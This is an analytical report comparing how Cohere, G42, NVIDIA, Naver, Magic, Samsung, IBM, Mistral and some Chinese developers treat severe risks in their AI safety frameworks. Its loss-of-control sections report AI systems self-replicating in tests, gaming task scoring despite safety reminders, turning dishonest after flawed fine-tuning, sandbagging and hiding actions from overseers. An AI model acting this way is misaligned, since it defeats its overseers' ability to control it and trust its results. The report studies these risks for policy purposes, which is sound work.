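| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage a company's data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
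| Malware | A user asks for code to spread in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere's likelihood ratings depend largely on where a model is used. Cohere rates both malicious harms as unlikely because businesses usually control what staff do with company systems, and it says the same models in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. NVIDIA also rates products by use, but it rates capabilities separately and keeps the highest rating. Cohere has no separate rating for capability, so a much stronger model used in the same setting could get the same four assessments.

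Cohere also checks for attacks on its models, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). It uses lists from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. One of the risks Cohere lists is "excessive agency", OWASP's term for a system with more permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. Cohere therefore considers the risk of an agent doing too much inside a customer's systems, which is close to the autonomous operation that G42 deferred.

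Refusing too often also counts as a harm. For example, a model that declined to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones would harm the applicants who sent them. Customers can choose a "strict" safety mode, for a large workforce, or a "contextual" one, for example for journalists who write about violent events.

Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mostly on rights and the current effects of technology, gave feedback on the framework. G42 consulted METR and SaferAI, which work on catastrophic risk, so each company's advisers matched the risks it chose to cover.

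### Why Cohere left out nuclear weapons and autonomy

Cohere acknowledges that other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. It objects that the research behind such thresholds is immature and not very transparent, and often lacks a clear threat model or tested methods. Its main example is studies of how language models might help somebody make a biological weapon. It says they look only at access to information, ignore the rest of the chain of events, and don't systematically compare models with other sources, such as the internet.

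Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It gives longer-term risks lower priority, but calls them important to consider and wants better methods for studying them. In its announcement of 11 February 2025, Cohere wrote more bluntly that it was "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025).

This argument has merit, and other signatories' frameworks supply some of the evidence for it. Magic named four dangerous abilities and still had no tests for them about seventeen months later. G42 named its tests but not the scores that would worry it. A threshold that nobody can measure doesn't protect anyone, and it may reassure people who assume that somebody is checking. Cohere can test a model for bias now, publish the result and fix what it finds. Employers already use AI to sort job applications, and testing a model's knowledge of uranium doesn't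 help an applicant who loses a job because of a biased summary.

The argument from setting is also sound, within limits. Somebody who wants help with a weapon has little reason to ask a bank's internal assistant, where they log in under their own name and their employer may keep records. A public chatbot or a downloaded model would be safer for them. Cohere could have added that its models trail the leading ones and so add little to what criminals can already get, which is the Frontier Model Forum's first test. It may have left this out because it also describes its models as "cutting-edge".

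But Cohere rates child sexual abuse material as unlikely in a business setting and very severe, and keeps it on its list of risks. A biological weapon would get the same two ratings, so the business setting can't be the reason for leaving biology out. The exclusion depends entirely on the claim that the evidence is weak.

That claim was already overstated for biology when Cohere made it. METR cites two studies from January 2024, by RAND and OpenAI, that compared participants who had only the internet with participants who also had a language model. Neither found a clear advantage for the groups with a model, which supports Cohere's doubts about the size of the risk at the time. But the studies made the comparison that Cohere said was missing, and they showed that a company could measure this risk. Cohere was right that such studies stop well short of a finished weapon.

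The evidence also changed within months, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that their newest models would help with biological weapons. If Cohere applied its own rule again today, it would probably cover biological risks. The case for excluding nuclear and radiological weapons is stronger, because the hardest step is getting the material, which a language model can't supply, though Cohere doesn't make that argument. There is more dispute about whether autonomy is still too speculative to cover.

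### Where the business setting stops protecting anyone

Many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own servers or in a private cloud, where Cohere has no access to their data. Where Cohere can see how people use a model, it watches for abuse and closes accounts. In private deployments the customer has to do the monitoring, so keeping misuse "low" depends on the customer's controls. That is reasonable for a bank, which has its own security staff and regulators.

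This reasoning doesn't work for a model that anybody can download. In June 2026 Cohere was advertising Command A+ as open source and calling it its most powerful language model yet. A stranger who downloads it isn't constrained by an employer or an acceptable-use policy. Cohere's own method requires a separate assessment for this new setting, which would presumably raise the malware rating from low, but the framework doesn't contain one.

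Cohere's launch rule has a related weakness. Cohere considers a model ready when tests show "no significant regressions" from the previous version, a standard it calls its "bright line". The chief scientist decides, with authority from the chief executive. Unlike NVIDIA's risk scores, this is at least a rule for making a decision. But it compares each model with the last one, so the safety of the earliest models sets the standard for the rest, and a series of small declines could each pass.

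The rule also does not account for new abilities. If a new Cohere model could write effective malware for the first time but refused such requests as often as the old one, its refusal score would show no regression, even though each failure to refuse would do far more damage.

Cohere promised to update the framework, but its website still presents version 1.0, and no successor appears to exist. Cohere may come under pressure to write one because the European Commission lists it as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Developers who follow it must always assess four specified risks, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Of these, version 1.0 covers part of cyber offence but leaves out CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so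 Cohere would need a very different document if it trained such a model.

### Samsung and IBM

Samsung and IBM also published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but METR counts neither among the twelve frameworks. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not set out a framework for severe risks. The list describes Samsung's document as a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre.

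Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* describes two processes. In the first, staff check the quality, privacy and origin of training data and keep records of each dataset and model. In the second, they test each model with public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and compare it with reference models. A red team then attacks the system in an isolated environment. If testers find a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the testers plan another assessment.

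Samsung names no biological, cyber or autonomy risk, sets no threshold and doesn't say when it would hold a model back. It doesn't defend these omissions, though it could fairly point out that a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to help somebody start a pandemic, and that the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced. It also doesn't discuss the particular difficulty of on-device AI, that the company may never see what people ask a model that works without a connection.

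By June 2026 Samsung had widened its list a little. Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page lists the risks it tests for, including misuse of generated results, leaks of personal information and "dangerous information", which could cover instructions for weapons, though Samsung doesn't say. Samsung reports that it met its obligations under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing the framework. That pledge is separate from the Seoul commitments and more general, though both came from the same summit. The promise to publish a framework on severe risks is in the commitments, which Samsung also signed, according to AGORA.

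IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Its full title includes the words "AI Safety and Governance Framework", but it is a news post about work that IBM was already doing. The most concrete part describes an October 2024 guide to IBM's Granite models, which has four steps: preparing data; training and aligning the model; evaluating it and screening it for vulnerabilities; and improving it through feedback. IBM also mentions its free, openly licensed models that detect risky prompts and responses.

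IBM refers to "a wide spectrum of risks" without listing them. It holds that AI is a tool whose performance depends on how people develop, train and use it, and that openness makes it safer because more people can find and fix its flaws. That argument is plausible for software bugs and bias but much weaker for weapons, because once somebody finds that an open model gives good advice on making a pathogen, IBM can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. IBM doesn't address this objection. In July 2026 its governance page was still about responsible technology in general, though IBM has also signed the EU's code.

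METR doesn't explain why Cohere's document counts as a framework when Samsung's and IBM's don't, and the difference is small. Cohere sets no capability thresholds either, and its document has only four of METR's nine common elements, the fewest of the twelve. The best reason for the distinction is that Cohere discussed the severe risks and explained why it was setting them aside, while Samsung and IBM give no explanation.

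### Six companies with no framework

METR also listed six signatories that had published no framework by December 2025. The table adds whether each appeared on the European Commission's list of code signatories in spring 2026:

| Company | Home | No published framework as of | Signed the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | China | December 2025 | No |
| Inflection AI | United States | December 2025 | No |
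| MiniMax | China | December 2025 | No |
| Mistral AI | France | June 2026 | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | December 2025 | No |
| Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai | China | June 2026 | No |

Inflection signed in May 2024, two months after Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff, so it was already much smaller than when it built its models. It once had a document called "Our policy on frontier safety", which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites, but METR evidently did not accept it as the framework promised in Seoul.

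The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi that makes the open Falcon models, has not published a framework. Distance from the American and British safety organisations doesn't explain this, because G42, based in the same city, published its framework before the Paris deadline with outside help.

The three Chinese companies had published no safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety documents, also lists "None found" under safety framework in its entry for *MiniMax Agent*, a product that writes code and does research for paying users.

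Zhipu has disclosed the most of the three. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. That reason conflicts with the purpose of the Seoul commitments, which ask a company to say in advance what it will do when a model becomes dangerous.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Zhipu. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had instead signed a shared set of Chinese industry commitments, last updated in July 2025. Signatories agree to define realistic baselines for safety risks and to run regular penetration tests that simulate possible threats. These commitments concern method, and none of the three companies has published its own document applying them. The institute's reviewers said Zhipu was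 more open than its Chinese peers, but called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

That guidance is more specific about severe risks than the companies are. The binding Chinese rules mostly concern unlawful content, which providers must remove and report. But China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025, also covers other risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it shows a growing concern with the abuse of open-source models and with loss of control. Both risks are relevant to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which have all released open-weight models. A company that wanted to write its own framework could start from the official Chinese one.

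Mistral has the least excuse for having no framework, because it has signed two promises that call for one. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in the summer of 2026 and reported that its leaders consistently play down severe risks. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a Mistral model card that bans customers from using its models to generate malicious code or disinformation or to develop weapons. The ban covers recognisable risk domains, but it doesn't commit Mistral to test whether a model could do any of these things.

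Mistral's newest safety product, Shieldstral, leaves the choice of risks to the developers who use it. Released in August 2026, it is a small open-weight model that checks what other models produce. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026), developers write their policy as questions, which Shieldstral answers yes or no. It therefore checks for pathogens only if a developer includes a question about them.

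Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. Under the passages of the EU code that METR quotes, a signatory with a systemic-risk model must give its full framework to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If Mistral has filed a framework, it should cover all four of the code's mandatory risks, including loss of control. But Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and filing one with the AI Office would not fulfill that promise.

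## Where the frameworks disagree: model or use, and loss of control

Two disagreements explain much of the difference between the frameworks. Some companies judge severe risk by what a model can do, while others judge it mainly by how customers will use the model. The companies also disagree on whether to cover loss of control, and Naver has changed its position on that since 2024.

### Three companies without capability thresholds

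By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds in December 2025. The exceptions were those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and all three companies closely consider how a model is used.

A company that sets a capability threshold commits, before it has the dangerous model, to stronger protection if a model has a specified ability. Later, its staff only have to find out whether the model has that ability. Without a threshold, they make the whole judgement after the company has paid for the training and while customers are waiting. But a threshold written early can go out of date, as Magic's 50% trigger did.

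A company can also promise to withhold a model without setting a threshold. METR finds a condition for halting deployment in Naver's 2024 framework but not in Magic's policy, which has four thresholds.

The count of nine companies with capability thresholds is also a little generous, because it includes xAI, whose quoted limits concern behaviour. On a strict reading, the count is eight. xAI aims to deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. An xAI model could become much more capable in biology without crossing either limit, as long as it kept refusing the restricted questions.

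Regulators have mostly sided with the majority. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, a developer must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, but only alongside capabilities. The Seoul commitments had allowed "deployment contexts" to serve as a basis for thresholds on their own, so the three companies' approach fits the 2024 pledge better than the 2025 code.

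### The case for judging the use

How much harm a model does often depends more on where it is used than on the model itself. Naver argues in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) that the same model can need different levels of safety in different services. A model that misreads a number does little damage when recommending a film but could kill somebody when recommending a dose of medicine. A company that relied only on thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks would treat the two services alike, because neither mistake involves those risks.

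Naver also makes a good point about combinations of models. A service may use one model to plan, a second to search and a third from another company to write the answer. Each could be well below every threshold, yet together they could do something that none would do alone. Developers with thresholds partly deal with this by testing models with tools, but they can't test every combination a customer might build.

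Companies that assess how a model is used also work with facts they can check. Cohere notes that who uses a model, how a customer deploys it and what data it is connected to all affect how risks arise. A supplier to a bank can find out all three before signing a contract. It is much harder to estimate what a stranger could achieve over months with a model's help, which a threshold for biological weapons requires.

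### The case for judging the model

The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use. A frontier model is a general-purpose technology, so its developer has to anticipate a far wider range of risks. Simkin and colleagues, writing for NVIDIA, concede much of this. They write that frontier models are hard to assess mainly because the conditions in which people will use them are open-ended. A method that starts from a model's intended use is hard to apply to a model that doesn't have one.

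The Forum also notes that the aviation industry mostly manages unintentional failures, whereas frontier frameworks focus more on misuse. This difference is a strong argument against judging by intended use. Engineers can study the conditions in which accidents are likely, but an attacker chooses the use and has good reason to choose one the developer did not intend.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone uses it, because someone could steal its weights while the developer is still testing it. A company that rates only services has no rating for a model at that stage.

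The two approaches overlap, because the companies that begin with capabilities also consider use later. According to the Forum, frameworks typically set two kinds of threshold in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. The second determines whether the developer may deploy the model or keep training it with those safeguards in place, and this depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI, for example, reassesses a model if the company significantly changes the conditions of release, such as by publishing the weights or letting customers retrain it. Meta tests its models with the tools that a particular attacker could be expected to have.

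The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has tried to give equal weight to the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this approach, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. The laboratory then uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks it considers intolerable.

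The frameworks disagree on whether a model's dangerous ability is enough, by itself, to oblige a company to act. Under G42's framework, it is. Under NVIDIA's, a dangerous ability brings more scrutiny but no set consequence. Under Cohere's framework, and Naver's since July 2026, how much a dangerous ability matters depends entirely on the setting in which the model is used.

### What intended use can tell about an open-weight model

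Open-weight models are the hardest to judge by use, because anyone can download them and run them on any computer. Two of the three parts of the Shanghai laboratory's analysis, the environment and the source of the threat, are therefore the same for every open-weight model. Only the third, capability, distinguishes one from another.

Intended use still helps a developer predict where accidents are likely and choose which tests to run, because honest customers will mostly follow it. Simkin and colleagues tell NVIDIA's engineers to record their assumptions about use in the model card so that customers can integrate the model safely. When a model has no specific use, the engineers apply their controls to the model and its training data, since there is no surrounding system to control. A stated purpose can also indicate what a model is able to do. If a developer advertises a model for laboratory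 work, it has probably trained the model on a good deal of biology, and that alone is a reason to test it. Licence terms also have some effect on companies that can be sued.

None of these measures would stop a criminal. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. In a separate report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that developers who publish weights may work differently from those who keep a model on their own servers. This is a fair description, but it doesn't show that the different practices are enough.

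Open models are widely used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai laboratory's updated report, cites data showing that they handled about a third of traffic in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. NVIDIA and Cohere, two of the three companies without capability thresholds, both publish model weights, so they cannot know how those models will eventually be used.

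### One model under six sets of rules

A hypothetical case illustrates the practical differences. Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model that scores 70% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and matches experts on questions about biology laboratory protocols. The company plans to publish the weights and states no intended use. Somebody will then run the model as an agent that acts without asking for approval.

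The table applies each set of rules as literally as possible:

| Framework | What the company would have to assess | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | The coding score passes the 50% trigger, so Magic needs tests for cyberoffence, AI R&D, autonomous replication and biological weapons | Development halts if the tests aren't ready. If they show danger, Magic must secure the weights, which rules out publishing them |
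| G42 | Biology and cyber scores against a model known to be safe, then in-depth tests if the scores don't settle the matter | If the model crosses either threshold, level 2 protection and no public weights. If it crosses neither, G42 may publish |
| NVIDIA | Use (rated 1), capabilities (4 or 5) and autonomy (5), then four hazards for frontier models | A detailed assessment and a committee decision. No result blocks release automatically |
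| Naver, 2024 | How much a general-purpose system needs guardrails, plus a quarterly check for loss of control if the model counts as frontier AI | Naver withholds the model until its safeguards prove effective |
| Naver, 2026 | The impact of a service built on the model on users, society and the service ecosystem | A "notable" risk. Naver sets safety measures in advance and can then launch |
| Cohere | The likelihood and severity of harms such as malware and insecure code, in a setting that Cohere has not yet assessed | Cohere can launch if tests find no significant regression from its previous model |

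Only Magic's and G42's current rules could require this model's weights to stay private permanently. Whether they would depends on test results, and G42 has not published the scores that would concern it. Magic would have to test the model's biology capabilities, but only because the model is also good at programming. The agent's freedom to act makes little difference under either company's rules. Both companies assume that anyone who obtains a model may run it in the most dangerous way, so G42 uses agent tools in its in-depth tests.

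Under NVIDIA's rules, the missing approval is enough by itself to earn the highest rating. But it matters who built the agent. Simkin and colleagues treat a downloadable model file as a component that needs further software before it becomes a system. If NVIDIA published the file and someone outside the company built the agent, an engineer could reasonably rate autonomy at 1 and rely on the capability rating alone, even though the public would face the same agent.

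Naver's 2024 and 2026 frameworks lead to opposite results for the same model. The 2024 framework would have required Naver to hold it back until the safeguards worked. The 2026 framework reserves the highest rating for fields that South Korean law treats as high-impact, so a general-purpose model cannot receive it, however capable it is. A modest model that scores loan applications could get a higher rating than one that gives expert advice on pathogens. Because Naver now assesses services, a model that it only published for download might not need a rating at all.

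Cohere would not have to examine the model's abilities in biology, but it would have to reassess the risks of a public download, because it accepts that a model's risks change with its setting. A careful reassessment would presumably raise its malware rating, but nothing in its rules connects that rating to the decision to launch. Samsung would test the model for toxicity, bias and truthfulness and have a red team attack it. IBM describes no step that strength in biology would trigger.

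The results reverse if the model is weak and the setting is dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a mediocre model, with little skill in biology or hacking, to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and no doctor has to approve the order. The model crosses none of Magic's or G42's thresholds, although G42 might catch the project in its separate review of sensitive uses. NVIDIA would rate the system 5, and Naver would have to assess its impact before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards. Cohere would probably rate the severity high. The companies that judge use have much better rules for this case.

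A company that makes general models therefore needs to judge both. But the Seoul commitments are about severe risks, and the first model could contribute to a mass killing, so capability thresholds are essential to such a pledge. Ratings by use are a useful supplement, and for most products they will matter more from day to day.

For ordinary harms, researchers could narrow the dispute further by taking a few years of model releases, rating each by capability and by use, and checking which rating better predicted the incidents that followed. NVIDIA is well placed to try this because it built its hazard repository partly from four public databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

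Catastrophes are too rare for that method, but two other kinds of evidence would help. When investigators catch somebody misusing a model, they could record which model it was, how the person got it and what its developer had said it was for. If most offenders used models against their stated purpose, that purpose would be a poor guide to severe risk. Researchers could also remove the refusals from the best open-weight models and measure how much the models then help beginners with the difficult steps of a biological or cyber task. Cohere and Naver would have a good reason to set these abilities aside if the models helped only a little, but a model's intended use would not justify doing so if they helped a lot.

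### Five treatments of loss of control

People lose control of an AI system only if it can act for a long time without help, has enough access to do damage, and does something its operators don't want and fail to stop. The five smaller signatories have looked at different parts of these conditions.

Magic's replication threshold is about what a model is able to do, while NVIDIA rates autonomy by the access a system has. G42 leaves loss of control for later, and the threshold for autonomous operation that it may add would also depend mostly on access.

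Naver's 2024 framework directly addressed the final outcome, human disempowerment, and included a periodic check that the 2026 framework dropped. Cohere explicitly sets aside autonomy and self-replication, but it checks for "excessive agency" in its customers' systems.

None of the five assesses whether a model tends to go beyond its instructions, but larger developers have started to. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* that METR compared described two illustrative levels at which a model would understand its situation and hide its actions well enough that the company could not rule out the model undermining human control. The April 2026 version added a tracked capability level for "stealth and situational awareness". Meta's first framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control as a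 third domain with its own catastrophic outcomes, while Naver has moved in the opposite direction.

OpenAI's approach is the most useful model for a small company that has doubts. In the version METR quotes, OpenAI set no thresholds for autonomous replication, undermining safeguards or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It called them "research categories" because they either needed more study before anyone could measure them rigorously, or caused no direct harm but could weaken protection against other risks. Cohere made a similar complaint about immature science but concluded that the subject could have lower priority, while OpenAI concluded that the work had to start now. G42's list of possible additions is a weaker version of OpenAI's approach, because G42 attached no research or date to it.

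### Is the threat still too immature to assess?

Cohere's doubts about the science were reasonable when it published its framework in February 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum still shared them about autonomy four months later. The many developments since then bear separately on what models can do and how they behave.

Researchers can now measure models' ability to self-replicate. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the blogger thomaster in *Don't Say I Didn't Warn You*. The blogger concludes that a model with internet access has better than even odds of copying itself to another machine, but the figure does not support this. It comes from controlled tests, and outside them a model would also meet defended computers, identity checks and people trying to stop it. Still, such a large rise in two years shows that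 the tests measure something, which answers the narrower claim that nobody can assess this ability.

Liu and colleagues say a model replicates if it sets up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. In February 2026 they made their tests harder by adding a scenario in which the model has limited resources and is under constant threat of termination. They selected thirteen models for the updated report as a whole, seven of them open, including MiniMax-M2.1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7. MiniMax and Zhipu are both Seoul signatories with no published framework. If an outside laboratory can examine their models for these risks, the developers could too.

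The length of task a model can complete matters because a model trying to escape control, or told by a criminal to spread, would have to work through many steps without help. METR tracks this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Liu and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

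A model that can finish long tasks may still have no tendency to do anything its operators dislike. But the trend weakens the argument that a small company can ignore autonomy because its models are behind. At that rate of doubling, the time horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year. A developer a year behind the leaders has models with about a third of their time horizon, and if the trend holds, it will have models as capable as today's best by the end of 2027. Being behind therefore justifies only a short delay in testing.

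Liu and colleagues also studied agents that build up their own memory and tools over time. These agents kept exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored and reusing unsafe tools, and explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. By contrast, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

Exploiting a scoring flaw is far less severe than the disempowerment Naver described in 2024. But the agents did something their operators did not want, and a warning did not reliably stop them.

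Cohere's complaint that the threat models are unclear is also somewhat weaker now that companies can take a concrete one from California's SB 53. As METR quotes it, the law covers a model that carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight", or does something that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. To count as a catastrophic risk, a single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

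Even Cohere's ordinary business customers have some reason for concern. Cohere expects them to fine-tune its models, and a few bad records in a hundred is not unusual in a company's files. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest in areas unrelated to the data when as little as 1% to 5% of it was flawed.

Cohere's rule is to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In February 2025 that was a reason to leave out autonomy. Researchers have since measured the ability and recorded agents that kept exploiting their tasks despite safety reminders, so under the same rule there is now a case for including it. The argument that the risk is too immature to cover still holds for its extreme end, because nobody can estimate the probability that such behaviour would lead to a permanent loss of control. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an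 AI-assisted pandemic either, and most of the twelve companies cover biological weapons.

The evidence also shows weaknesses in some of the frameworks that do cover autonomy. NVIDIA rates an agent by how much freedom its operators give it, so an agent that keeps to its limits gets the same rating as one that looks for ways around them. To fix this, NVIDIA would have to test whether an agent stays within its permissions, as well as record what they are. G42's deferred threshold has a similar gap, because it covers decisions that people delegate to a system but not those the system takes for itself. Magic's threshold holds up best, because tests now exist for much of what it describes. It would still miss a model that could not copy itself but often ignored its limits.

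Naver could restore loss of control as a category for its agents without taking a position on human disempowerment. The milder cases would include overspending and unauthorised purchases.

### What would settle the second dispute

The clearest evidence of whether models can replicate themselves would come from complete attempts under realistic conditions. A model would have to find money, rent a server from a provider that checks identities, install itself and keep running while defenders looked for it. If the strongest open-weight models failed at this even with their refusals removed, a small developer could reasonably leave replication out of its framework for now and publish the result as its reason. If they succeeded, every company that publishes weights would need a threshold for replication, because nobody could recall the copies.

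The most useful data on behaviour would be how often agents exceed their permissions in normal work and how long it takes somebody to notice. NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere all build agents or sell models that run them, so each could collect this data from its own products and from customers who agree to share it. A very low rate with quick detection would support Cohere's view that ordinary security controls are enough. If the rate rose with time horizons, companies would need to test for this behaviour before release.

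Reassuring results will become harder to trust, however, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues test for sandbagging, and Google DeepMind now tracks whether models understand their own situation. A small developer whose models are still too weak to recognise a test can get fairly reliable results from cheap tests, but that may not be true in a year or two. A company that intends to use clean test results to justify leaving out loss of control should therefore run the tests now.

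## Do the companies justify and test their choices?

A company that leaves a risk out of its framework can explain why and can test its models to show that they lack the dangerous ability. SaferAI, which advised G42, has checked all twelve frameworks for such explanations and for promises to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria. The March 2026 revision has an appendix with quotations and reasons for the scores.

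### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since those industries had decades to develop such practices and AI companies have had a few years. A company gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the topic, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for fuller treatment. A company scores lower for saying it "may" do something than for saying it will.

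The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification is how a company finds risks and chooses which ones to address. Analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and where it sets thresholds. Treatment covers safeguards and testing, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
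|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver (2024 framework) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

None of the twelve companies scored well. Anthropic came first with 34%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and Cohere came last.

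Small differences in these scores mean little, because the study's figures are sometimes inconsistent. G42's governance score is 38% in the main table and 42% in the appendix, and its internal audit score is 10%, 25% or 50% depending on the page. OpenAI leads on analysis and evaluation in one table, while Meta leads in another. These inconsistencies don't cast doubt on the gap between G42 and Cohere, but Magic's one-point lead over Naver is too small to rely on.

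The ranking also depends on what a reviewer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Did they explain what they left out?

Two of the criteria directly concern the choice of risks. The first is whether the company covers the expected ones, which for a developer of language models are cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation, automated AI R&D and loss of control, ideally with loss of control broken down into parts such as deception and replication. The second is whether it gives good reasons for leaving any of them out.

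| Company | Coverage of known risks | Reasons for exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% |
| Naver (2024 framework) | 25% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% |

A company can leave risks out and still score well on both of SaferAI's criteria if it supports the decision with scientific literature, its own published threat analysis or the judgement of named outside experts. The criteria therefore don't require every company to cover the same risks as the largest developers. Cohere fell short because it argued for its choices without providing such evidence.

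Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 scored above 10% on reasons. OpenAI scored highest, at 50%, because it published the conditions a risk must meet before the company tracks it: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. These closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's four features. But OpenAI didn't say which condition each excluded risk had failed.

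**Magic** has the widest coverage of the five, as wide as Anthropic's. Its four threat models leave out manipulation and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company gives no reason for these omissions. It could have justified them briefly, since it trains models to write code.

NVIDIA named three of the five expected risks (cyber offence, CBRN and manipulation), while G42 named only cyber offence and the biological part of CBRN. Both got 25% for coverage because the scoring scale has no step between 25% and 50%, so the scores don't show this difference. NVIDIA's 10% for reasons is consistent with its framework, which does not discuss replication or AI R&D.

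**Naver** scored 25% for coverage because it named loss of control and biochemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues objected that Naver had based its choice on harms that "many people voice concern over", and wanted it to consult research so that it wouldn't miss risks experts had identified. Naver has since replaced that framework with version 2.0, which would almost certainly score lower on coverage and no higher on the reasons it gives for its choices.

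Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that both companies had weakened some promises without clear justification. They contrast this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause unilaterally but published a long explanation. Naver's July 2026 rewrite, which dropped loss of control as a risk without explanation, is closer to the xAI and Google DeepMind cases.

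Cohere did poorly on coverage because it declined to consider loss of control or CBRN risks. In the written assessment, Stelling and colleagues call this a "serious limitation" and say that ruling out such risks requires a great deal of confidence. They also say Cohere should have cited the studies it found inadequate and explained what would change its position.

Cohere has some grounds for complaint, because it argued its case in public and scored only 10%, while Magic and Naver said nothing and scored 0%. But the request for citations is fair, and meeting it would have helped Cohere. The obvious studies to cite were the RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024, which made the comparison that Cohere said was missing.

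Giving better reasons would also have taken little effort. If Cohere had earned 75% on both criteria, by citing evidence and naming the findings that would make it reconsider, its score for risk identification would have risen from 7% to about 34%, higher than any of the twelve companies achieved. Its overall score would have risen from 8% to about 14% without any new tests or safeguards.

### G42's score and its adviser

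G42 shares second place for reasons with Anthropic, because it named the outside experts who helped it choose and described when it would reconsider.

One of the experts G42 named was SaferAI itself, which contributed to G42's framework. The study discloses this more than once, but SaferAI still gave G42 credit for consulting it. The same consultation earned G42 50% on another criterion, outside validation of its risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could lead to harm. That is the joint highest score of the twelve, although, according to the written assessment, G42 described expert input and not how anybody had validated a model.

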